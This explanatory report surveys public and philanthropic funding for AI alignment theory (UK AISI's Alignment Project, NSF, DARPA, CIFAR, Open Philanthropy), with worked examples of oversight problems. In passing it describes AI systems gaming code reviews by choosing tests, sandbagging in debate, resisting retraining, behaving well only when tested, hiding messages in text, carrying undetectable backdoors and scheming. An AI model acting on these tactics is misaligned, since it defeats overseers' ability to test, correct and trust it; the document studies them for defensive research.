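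One open question is how long it takes to find a good estimator. The current proof that one exists uses an exponential-time algorithm, which is impractical for large problems. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable in general, and asked researchers to prove it or find a counterexample. It also asked them to look for natural assumptions under which a fast algorithm would work. A mathematician could do this work without training a model. If no realistic assumption is enough, the theorem may describe estimators that nobody can train.

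A fast algorithm would still leave other gaps. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that AISI would like to reduce. The guarantee applies at an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy, but training may stop before reaching one. The guarantee also allows a small share of wrong answers, which may be acceptable in a chatbot but not in a system where one mistake could cause a catastrophe. A debater might also hold back its best arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. AISI considers every debate protocol so far to fall short in some way.

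Some of the other complexity questions don't involve debate. For example, a programming task may have thousands of equally good solutions, and a hostile AI could choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack. One defence would be to run each answer through a hash function, which turns any text into a short, random-looking string, and accept only answers that produce a particular string. But if about one text in a thousand passes, the AI can reword the harmful solution until it passes, which would take about a thousand tries. AISI wants a method that limits the substance of the answer as well as its wording.

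### What can economists add?

Economists have long studied how to get good work from someone whose abilities and aims are partly hidden. One starting point in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is economist Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result on contracts with an agent who may have options the employer doesn't know about.

Here is a simple case. A company knows of one job that a contractor could do, which would produce £100 and cost the contractor £9 in effort. It offers 30% of whatever the contractor produces. The known job would leave the contractor with £21, so the contractor will choose something else only if it pays at least that much. Any alternative must therefore produce at least £70, since 30% of anything less would be under £21 even if the work took no effort. The company keeps 70%, so it gets at least £49 on average, whatever else the contractor can do. For a share *s*, output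 *y* and cost *c*, the guaranteed amount is

(1 − s)(y − c/s).

Carroll proved that no more complicated contract offers a better guarantee. But the proof assumes that the contractor cannot seriously harm the company, which is too optimistic for an AI whose abilities nobody fully knows. Suppose an AI working on the same terms finds an action that produces £110 for the same effort but has a 1% chance of causing £10,000 of damage elsewhere. If the AI bears none of the damage, it will choose this action because its 30% share is larger. The company would keep £77 and lose an average of £100.

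AISI's open question is which arrangement would be best when such actions are possible. Stricter rules would prevent some disasters, but they would also stop the AI from doing useful things that nobody had anticipated, and those are a large part of the reason to use a capable AI. Unlike employers of people, developers can also change an AI's aims through training. An AI that understood this might act to prevent the change.

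### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The funded projects span only eight countries, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Most rejections came at the first stage and, if AISI kept to its timetable, quickly. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set a deadline of 10 September 2025 for first applications, and AISI promised results a week later. It judged these applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a member of AISI's staff.

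In February, UK AISI described the £27 million as money available for research. By August, its main web page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, stated that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. These figures give an average grant of roughly £450,000.

### Five of the projects

One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. Part of the system tracks where web data comes from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can separate facts from opinions. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency (the tendency to pursue goals of its own) as possible. This resembles the prover-verifier games in AISI's complexity questions, where a weaker but trusted system learns by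 questioning a stronger, untrusted one. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow them, but this helps only if the words reflect what determines the system's answers.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study mechanism design, which is about choosing rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome, and information design, which is about who learns what. Information design matters for oversight because an AI that chooses how its work is tested can get unsafe work approved without lying. Suppose 30% of the code an AI writes is safe, and a reviewer approves any code that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The AI can pick a test that passes all the safe code and three-sevenths of the unsafe code. Half of the code that passes is then safe, so the reviewer approves all of it. This gets 60% of the AI's code approved,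 even though half of that code is unsafe and the reviewer has reasoned correctly.

Bergemann and Morris's project models how an AI adapts to its users' preferences over time. It also studies what an AI should remember, because developers can make an AI forget things, which no employer can do with a person. In September 2026, Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Morris released *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a paper on closely related questions. The Knowledge Problem blog post *What transactive energy already knows* summarises the paper's subject as governing an agent whose abilities and objectives nobody can fully observe, using only preferences, beliefs and incentives. The theory therefore does not depend on how the AI works inside, but its results apply to a language model only to the extent that the model behaves as if it has preferences and acts on them consistently.

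Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. Ordinary optimisers behave somewhat like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which comes to rest in a valley that is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser that conserves energy, so the ball keeps moving and physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each region. The project will test this on larger models and try to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. AISI's learning-theory questions include a similar one about which optimisers favour helpful over deceptive behaviour.

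Even if the calculation works, someone will have to find out which regions contain aligned models. The project will also test whether a change to the network's design speeds up training and improves performance. AI companies would want those improvements even if they didn't help with alignment, so this project depends less on public money than most theoretical work.

Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, has a more general project. He will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Researchers could use such a model to identify which features of training matter most, then look for those features in real systems. Its value will depend on whether it predicts anything beyond the assumptions built into it.

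The fifth project is experimental. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany are studying test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass a safety evaluation and still be dangerous in use. According to ELLIS Institute (2026), a two-year grant pays for five full-time researchers. The team plans to publish benchmarks, methods for detecting test awareness inside a model, and recipes for deliberately training test-aware models for others to study. It will also release code for changing a model's internal activity, which researchers could use to make a model less aware of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

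### How much of it was theory?

AISI says the 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The table sorts eleven awards that AISI, its Canadian partner or the recipients' institutions have described. An award counts as theory if the project, as described, would mainly produce models or guarantees, and as experiment if it would mainly produce AI systems, data or tests. It counts as mixed if the project would produce both or if the description is too unclear to tell. Each project's field is the one whose methods it mainly uses.

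Four of the eleven are Canadian. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If those are Canadian dollars, each award is worth roughly £90,000 a year. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) calls them part of the Alignment Project, although AISI may not count them all among its 60. Another award went to economists at the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) and Northwestern University (TSE, 2026, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*).

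| Researchers | Subject | Field | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Incentives, information and memory for AI systems | Economics | Theory |
| Smolin and Dworczak | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Economics | Theory |
| Jin | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Game theory | Theory |
| Van Roy | How training can produce misalignment | Management science | Theory |
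| Kong | Whether further training can reliably correct bad behaviour | Statistics | Theory |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Data needed to reflect honest human preferences | Statistics | Mixed |
| Jiang | Estimating the rate of very rare failures | Statistics | Mixed |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A more predictable optimiser | Physics | Mixed |
| Kahn | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning | Physics | Experiment |
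| LawZero | Scientist AI | Machine learning | Experiment |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Test awareness | Machine learning | Experiment |

By this rule, five awards are theory, three are experimental and three are mixed. Statistics accounts for three awards; economics, physics and machine learning for two each; and game theory and management science for one each. None of the eleven is clearly agent foundations. These awards are less than a fifth of the 60, and the institutions that publicised them may not be typical, so the overall proportions could be quite different. Still, five theory projects are a notable addition to a field that had so few theorists.

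Some of these projects also bring in established methods that AI researchers have rarely used. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, for example, works on failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a tester would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Statisticians have tools for estimating the risk of rare events without waiting for them to happen, and Jiang plans to apply these to language models.

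The fund has also supported work close to what AI companies already do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's general training on text and its final tuning, and developers can use it to teach the model about good behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published on similar methods that spring. Independent tests of those methods are useful, but it is hard to argue that the safety community underrates the subject.

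### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million added after its launch. AISI's announcement doesn't include figures for Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft, so companies' total share was probably larger.

OpenAI said it wanted to support ideas that researchers could pursue outside the leading AI companies. Company funding helps make up for the lack of commercial incentives for theory, but it could also create a conflict of interest, because the companies are helping to pay for research that may reveal flaws in their products or methods. AISI also has reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies, as it relies on them for early access to their models.

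The fund's main claimed safeguard is that donors do not choose the projects. Business Today (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its money did not create a new selection process or "influence the existing process". AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant.

The dates partly support OpenAI's claim. AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, and the ELLIS Institute announced its award on 10 February 2026, more than a week before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. The research agenda was even older. OpenAI therefore had little opportunity to shape the first round, unless it was involved privately before the announcement. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the project from the start, so the dates don't show whether they influenced it.

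UK AISI says its advisory board guides the fund's direction and research focus. The advisers include Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Bengio, whose non-profit won a grant and whose research AISI cites in its list of questions. Qualified advisers in a small field will often have ties to applicants. AISI could make those ties less of a concern by publishing its rules on when advisers and reviewers must step aside, but its announcement of the awards mentions no such rules.

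### The second round

When AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. In March 2026, it still had this plan on its website. By 13 August, it had updated the website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason in the notice for changing its plans, though a second round would have needed new money if the first had used the whole £27 million, as the website then implied. At the end of May, UK AISI's *Grants* listed only two other schemes, both older than the Alignment Project. One was the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for AI safety and security research, and the other, on risks to society's wider systems, had already closed to applicants.

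The change matters most for the 41 teams that reached the shortlist and got no grant. They had spent weeks developing full proposals with AISI's help and could have improved them for a summer round. The Challenge Fund's maximum grant is less than half the Alignment Project's average, so many teams would have to shrink their projects to apply there.

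## What have other government schemes paid for?

AISI, the US National Science Foundation, the US military research agency DARPA and the Canadian research institute CIFAR have also run smaller schemes for AI safety research. Most of the grants they have announced are for making robots and vehicles reliable, securing AI systems, or studying AI's effects on society. Only a few are for alignment theory, but the American programmes drew control engineers and mathematicians into work on AI safety.

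### NSF's end-to-end guarantees

NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and its main funder, the Good Ventures foundation. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for about 18 awards. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million, a quarter of the programme's budget.

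Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would prove or measure it. NSF called this end-to-end safety. Take an imaginary car that travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

A proof about the brakes alone would show that a car is safe if it starts braking 25 metres from an obstacle. But the car uses a neural network to estimate that distance from a camera image. If the network can overestimate by up to 3 metres, the car must start braking when its estimate reaches 28 metres. The researchers would also have to justify the 3-metre figure in fog, or state that the guarantee does not cover fog.

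NSF refused projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy, which kept out a lot of ordinary machine learning relabelled as safety research. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers. Alignment was eligible, since NSF's examples of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives". Every application needed a plan for validating its methods through simulations, prototypes and real systems, which ruled out pure theory.

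In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Judging by NSF's summaries, eight were about robots, vehicles, power systems or the reinforcement-learning methods used to control them. Two were about generative AI, and one was about detecting data unlike anything a model had seen in training. The GRASP Laboratory, a robotics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that its members had won two of the awards. The project closest to theoretical alignment was at Harvard, where researchers planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour.

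*NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, lists 21 talks that grantees from both rounds gave in February 2025. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke on the impossibility of strong watermarking. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text or images as AI-made, and a strong one could not be removed without spoiling the content. This is theory about generative AI, but it helps people trace a model's output and has little to do with the model's goals.

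Some of the robotics work was closer to alignment. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah spoke on guarantees for robots that learn what people want. For example, a person might walk around a rug to keep it clean or to avoid a cable underneath it, and a robot that watches and guesses wrong could learn the wrong goal. The same problem arises when a language model learns from human feedback. The guarantees limit how much worse a robot's plan could be than the best plan, allowing for all the goals that plausibly fit what the robot saw.

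According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the meeting's report, most grantees came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems, which are machines run by software. This helps to explain the emphasis on machines. Researchers in these fields have long experience of proving that a machine stays within a safe region, such as by showing that a drone never hits the ceiling. However, formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. For example, no equation defines a misleading answer.

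The organisers tried to fill this gap by inviting machine-learning theorists and language-model researchers to the meeting, and the report proposed a research programme that would bring all these communities together. NSF has not extended the original programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The call had only two deadlines, and NSF now lists it as archived. Some of the research continues, including a second-round grant that runs until September 2027, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for cyber-physical systems research.

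### DARPA: can mathematics predict what a model will do?

DARPA wanted more mathematics than NSF did. In its 2024 call for a three-year programme, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA expected pure mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and statisticians to lead the theory teams. These teams would look for proofs about generalisation, meaning how well a model's results on tested questions carry over to untested ones. Other teams would check the theory on open models such as Llama. DARPA's web page for the programme gives as the reason that even a simple rewording of a question may produce a different answer.

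One tool DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If *f* is the function and *L* the limit, then for any two inputs *x* and *y*,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|.

Let *f* measure how strongly a model prefers its answer to the alternatives, so that the answer changes only if *f* falls to zero. Let *L* be the limit on how much *f* can change per unit of distance between questions. If *f* is 10 on a tested question and *L* is 2, the model must give the same answer to every question less than 5 units away, so nobody has to test those questions. But the limit researchers can prove for a large network is often so loose that the guaranteed region is tiny.

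Alignment researchers also want to know how a model will behave outside its tests, so the programme could produce mathematics they can use. But DARPA's programme focuses on what models can do and hardly addresses what they aim at. Its accuracy target also suits typical performance better than rare disasters. At the simplest level, the theory has to predict a model's test result to within 5%. If a model gets 80% of a set of questions right, a forecast of 76% would pass. A forecast that accurate could still miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

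DARPA has funded both the theory and the testing it sought in the call, though few sums are public. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a listing of US government contracts, records an award to the research institute SRI International in May 2025. The software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million evaluation contract that December in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

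AI Forge, a newer programme that DARPA developed with NSF, is more directly concerned with alignment. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out challenges for university teams in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (which NSF describes as keeping AI working as intended under deliberate attack). DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. AISI uses the term much more narrowly, to mean stopping harmful actions that AI systems attempt.

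One of the control challenges concerns two standard alignment problems: a training objective may fail to capture what people want, and behaviour that worked in training may fail in a new situation. DARPA wants models that detect when they are uncertain and stop to ask for guidance. In another challenge, researchers are to design a secure enclosure for an AI agent whose learned goals may differ from its operator's. DARPA wants these enclosures to be provably secure, so some of the work could use formal methods.

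DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. That is less convincing for interpretability, since the leading AI companies already publish a lot about it. Eight of those companies also helped decide on the challenges at a workshop in January 2026, along with AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. AI Forge therefore seems more likely to bring new universities into existing approaches than to start new ones.

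### AISI's smaller grants

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) first grant scheme aimed to protect society from AI's side effects. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, AISI announced 20 Systemic Safety Grants of up to £200,000, chosen from over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers helped narrow these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. Topics include training for workers, AI in courts, disinformation during emergencies, and the privacy risks of AI in wearable devices. Three projects study how groups of AI agents cooperate or compete.

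The Oxford roboticist Nick Hawes and philosopher Ruth Chang received a grant for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model", which is closer to agent foundations than almost anything else in these schemes. Chang has long argued that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose someone can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. If the careers were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't.

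An AI that gives each option a single score can't represent parity. If two careers have equal scores, any small improvement to one makes it better, and if the scores are unequal, one was already better. The AI will therefore judge one option better in choices that people would want to make for themselves. An AI that recognised parity could leave those choices to them.

UK AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025 for universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. It lists cyber-attacks and misuse among the fund's subjects but also accepts other proposals on safe and secure AI. Applicants could get a decision within about ten weeks. Grants start at £50,000, and AISI normally pays monthly in arrears after receiving milestone reports. A team building a test can plan milestones more easily than a mathematician who doesn't know whether a theorem is true. AISI's grants page does not list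 the winners.

### Canada's questions for theorists

The four Canadian awards CIFAR made under the Alignment Project are small, but they fund alignment research. The French version of the project's call, CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement*, includes several theoretical questions about what AI systems can hide.

CIFAR wants to know whether theory can set an upper limit on how much information a model could hide in ordinary text, and how well paraphrasing the text would remove the hidden message. A model that can choose between two equally good words at 100 places in a report can hide 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, without making the report read oddly.

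Another question concerns backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to insert a backdoor that cannot be detected, provided a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. Their method needed a network with a special algebraic structure, so CIFAR asks whether it can work with fewer restrictions. If it can, some dangerous models could pass any practical inspection. A mathematician could answer this question without the system-building or testing that NSF expects of its applicants.

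### How much of this was alignment theory?

The table separates alignment theory from the other work that these schemes support.

| Scheme | Money announced | Main subject | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m | Guarantees for robots, vehicles and power systems | A few related projects |
| Artificial Intelligence Quantified | $3.7m to Kitware; other sums not given here | Predicting what generative models can do | Relevant mathematics, but about capabilities |
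| AI Forge | Up to $1.5m per project in the first cycle | Interpretability, control and robustness | Possible under some challenges |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects | Social effects and security | One project on decision theory |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000–200,000 per project | AI safety and security | Eligible, but no list of winners |
| CIFAR's awards | Four grants of $165,000 | Alignment | A central part of the call |

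NSF and DARPA did more to diversify AI safety than alignment. They funded researchers from established disciplines with their own methods of proof, but most of the work dealt with machines that have well-defined tasks or with measuring capabilities. The funding could still help alignment later if those researchers move on to language models, as the organisers of the 2025 meeting hoped they would.

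### What public money can and cannot reach

Government agencies can reach university departments that have little contact with AI safety donors. The AI Forge programme's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026, from MIT to the University of Central Arkansas, but no projects were active yet. AI Forge grants can pay for professors' time, postdoctoral salaries and students. NSF's three- and four-year grants could support a doctoral student for much of a degree, long enough to learn a new field and write more than one paper.

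Open Philanthropy helped pay for NSF's programme. This let it reach NSF's researchers, but it gave up some control over the subject, and NSF barred Open Philanthropy's staff from taking part in any proposal. Public funding does not always last longer than philanthropic funding. AI Forge projects and the Systemic Safety Grants run for only 12 months, and AI Forge teams must demonstrate their results at the end.

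Eligibility rules exclude many possible theorists. NSF accepted only US universities and non-profits, while ARIA could pay an individual for a year of theory. AI Forge requires lead investigators to be US citizens or permanent residents, so a foreign professor on a temporary work visa can join a team but not lead it. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, so a university where both a mathematician and an interpretability group have good ideas must choose between them. The interpretability group will probably find it easier to promise a demonstration within a year.

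Political priorities also change faster than research careers. In 2023 NSF excluded defence against attackers from its safety programme, but by 2026 it was backing AI Forge, which has such defence as one of its three main subjects and national security as its stated purpose. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the White House's senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for making AI safe.

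## How much room did philanthropic calls for proposals leave for theory?

Charitable foundations often choose research projects through requests for proposals, public calls in which a funder lists the work it wants. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, issued one in 2025 that offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy welcomed theory about how neural networks learn and how often they fail, but discouraged applications on agent foundations and on entirely new approaches. Most smaller funders asked for experiments or left the subject open.

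### Stars and daggers

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million within five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It starred eight research areas that it was especially eager to fund, put a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar, and left the other ten unmarked. It advised anyone considering several areas to avoid the daggered ones.

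Seven of the eight stars went to experimental work on language models, such as looking for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules, or testing whether a model could sabotage its overseers. Theorists had four main places to apply:

| Area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour | Star | Ways to calculate how often a model will do something too rare to see in tests |
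| Inductive biases | None | Theory of what networks learn, checked against real networks |
| Conceptual clarity about AI risk | Dagger | Careful writing about risks and research plans, and research on the nature of agency |
| New moonshots | Dagger | Entirely new technical plans for aligning superhuman AI |

Only the first two are mainly theoretical. Much of the work under conceptual clarity would be essays, for example on how an existing research programme is supposed to reduce risk, and a moonshot could be experimental.

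The call included agent foundations as a second topic under conceptual clarity. In its detailed guide to the call, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it might support "foundational research into the nature of agency and intelligence". Its sample questions were how to identify an agent, which superintelligent minds would keep the same goals after reflecting on them, and whether an AI represents its goals separately from its beliefs. Applicants needed a strong record in "philosophically challenging domains".

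The third area marked with a dagger was designing language models that are easier to understand, so Open Philanthropy was not marking areas down for being mathematical. Applicants in that area had to plan on eventually building a model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The call was also broader than Open Philanthropy's earlier *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which accepted only projects that worked with deep learning systems.

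### Estimating failures too rare to see

An AI may misbehave only in situations that almost never come up in testing but are common once people use it. The starred theory area builds on a problem posed by the researchers Wu and Hilton. They want to estimate the probability of a particular kind of output, given a model and an exact description of the inputs it will receive, even when random sampling would never find such an output.

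Suppose a model deletes its activity log only when a request has three unusual features, each of which appears independently in one request in 1,000. The model would then delete the log on average once in a billion requests, and random testing would almost certainly miss it.

One solution is importance sampling. The tester writes requests in which each feature appears half the time, so one in eight has all three. Those requests are now far too common, and the tester corrects for this by giving each a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion. The estimate is then

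1/8 × 8/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

A few hundred requests would be enough to get a rough answer. But the tester has to know which features to make common, and with a real model, perhaps nobody knows.

A white-box method instead uses activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes a request. Suppose one activation shows how close the model is to deleting the log, and the model deletes the log whenever that activation exceeds 6. In a million ordinary requests it never gets that high, but its values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one value in a billion on such a curve is above 6, so the tester can estimate the failure rate without seeing a failure. Open Philanthropy was most interested in methods of this kind, called activation extrapolation, because they may work even when importance sampling can't find the behaviour.

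The estimate is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, the failure would be about 25 times as common. Real networks also have thousands of activations that affect one another and need not follow a bell curve. A fundable project might therefore develop a better mathematical description of extreme activations and prove when the resulting estimates are accurate. It might also test the estimates on a model that fails often enough for researchers to count the failures directly, which Open Philanthropy particularly wanted.

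Even a perfect estimate applies only to the inputs the researchers described. If each of the three features appeared in one in ten real requests, the model would delete its log once in every thousand requests, a million times as often as predicted.

### Predicting what a network will learn

Open Philanthropy hoped that a theory of inductive biases could show how likely training is to produce scheming, in which a model behaves well in order to pursue some other aim later. Many networks can fit the same training data but behave differently in new situations. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a training process that determine which of these networks it produces.

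Existing theory is a long way from this. One classic type of guarantee says that a network's error rate on new data will exceed its error rate in training by at most about

√(d/n),

where *d* measures how many patterns the network is able to fit and *n* is the number of training examples. If *d* is ten million and *n* is one million, the limit is about 3.2, or 320 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the guarantee is worthless, although a network of that size might get 95% of new cases right.

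Part of the explanation for why neural networks do so well must lie in the data. According to the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over every pattern the world could follow. A theory of the networks' success therefore has to identify what is special about the patterns in real data. Open Philanthropy wanted theorists to work on this problem, and hoped that solving it would also help predict how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

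Another suggested project connects inductive biases with scheming more directly. Suppose training favours programs with short descriptions, and each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a given program. Suppose also that a schemer's description is three bits shorter than a sincerely helpful model's, because almost any simple goal would give the schemer a reason to act helpful. Training is then eight times as likely to find the schemer as the helpful model.

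But a schemer also has to work out, every time, that acting helpful serves its real goal. Suppose this makes it run ten times as long, and training also favours programs in proportion to their speed, a preference researchers call a speed prior. The helpful model then comes out ahead by 10 to 8. These numbers are invented, but they show why the relative strength of the two biases matters.

Open Philanthropy suggested investigating whether such ideas have any counterpart in how developers train networks. They may not, because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so a schemer's extra reasoning might require no additional computation if the network has spare capacity. A theorist would have to define speed for a neural network, show that training favours it, and find out whether the effect is large enough to matter.

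Other suggestions included studying how real networks differ from the idealised ones in singular learning theory, and whether long-term goals first form late in training, when developers teach a model how to behave.

### Was this too narrow a definition of theory?

Open Philanthropy's rules required most theory to be about neural networks. The funder would not consider work on inductive biases that relied heavily on unrealistic assumptions, and it expected theorists to check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims. Someone who studied agents in general would have to apply in a research area marked with a dagger.

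The foundation gave two reasons for its high bar on agency research. It thought the subject had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it feared that its staff could not tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It also believed that careful experiments usually answered questions about today's models better than mathematics did. It saw a need for theory mainly where experiments would have to cover every possible input, or where people could no longer trust what an AI told them.

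Requiring theorists to test their claims on real networks is reasonable in learning theory, where a correct theorem, like the guarantee above, may have little bearing on practice. The requirement is harder to justify in agent foundations because some of the field's questions, such as whether an agent would keep its goals while building a more capable successor, concern systems that don't exist yet. Open Philanthropy accepted that this was part of the reason the field had so little contact with real AI. It preferred but didn't require experiments in this area, such as testing a method for recognising agents in simulated worlds where simple agents emerge on their own.

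New theories also tend to start from unrealistic assumptions and relax them later. The 2018 debate theorem, for example, assumed ideal debaters. A strict rule against such assumptions could have excluded this theorem, which led to prover-estimator debate.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its call that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew, and this bias could perpetuate itself. Two of its programme officers had backgrounds in experimental work. Jake Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, and Max Nadeau had studied robustness and interpretability. Both appear in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, in which MATS, an AI safety training programme, advertises its places for junior grantmakers. These recruits might write a section of a future call, usually after a long literature review and conversations with outside experts. A subject with few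 papers and few experts is at a disadvantage in that process. Funders can hire outside reviewers to judge unfamiliar work, as the UK AI Security Institute and ARIA both did.

The moonshots area has a similar problem. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was "extremely far from certain" that existing research directions would make superintelligent AI safe, and that the assumptions behind them might be wrong or confused. But applicants with a new approach had to make a strong case that its central problems were tractable, explain how it would deal with scheming, and show a record of progress in another field where feedback is scarce. Open Philanthropy also preferred methods that might compete with language models on computing costs. Few untested ideas could meet all these conditions, although it offered to consider short planning grants to develop them.

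Open Philanthropy's wider case for theory was stronger than these conditions suggest. Basic research often takes decades to become useful, which might be too long if AI keeps improving quickly. Open Philanthropy replied that dangerous AI might take many years to arrive, society might slow its development, or AI assistants might do much of the basic research.

Some of the criticism concerned topics other than theory. One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the guide, which Open Philanthropy (2025) posted for feedback, regretted that so few areas were about building AI that does what its developers intend. They wanted more work on training models through debate, and on rewarding an AI for each step that people approve of instead of only for the final result. Rewarding approved steps could stop a coding agent from learning to skip error checks because that makes its program look faster.

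Another commenter replied that AI companies would adopt such methods anyway if they improved the product and ignore them otherwise, so charities would do better to fund moonshots. The first commenter expected little from moonshots, and argued that the methods took so much trial and error that a company that first tried one when it urgently needed it would probably get poor results. The second commenter later conceded being at least partly wrong, though neither commenter asked for more agent foundations work.

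### What the call paid for

The renamed foundation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that spending on technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The letter attributes part of the increase to the call but does not give a total for the call itself.

The public records don't allow a reliable estimate of how much funding went to theory. Open Philanthropy's online grant list gives each grant's title and recipient, and usually the amount, but not its research area. For example, an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin is titled "AI Safety Research", which could mean theory or experiments.

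It is often unclear which grants came from the call. Good Ventures states that the call led to a $1.1 million grant for Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, to work with outside researchers. But it doesn't mention the call in its entry for the best-known theory grant of the period, $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin. Aaronson works on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, and his group is to work on several topics where that field overlaps with AI safety. If the grant came from the call, it would be about 4% of the planned $40 million. It is about 1% of Coefficient Giving's technical safety total for 2025.

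At least two other grants on the list could include theory. The University of Illinois received $615,000 for work on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let an AI company prove facts about a model to an auditor without revealing the model. Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, received $1.56 million for operating expenses. Theory got some of the foundation's money, but these examples don't show what share.

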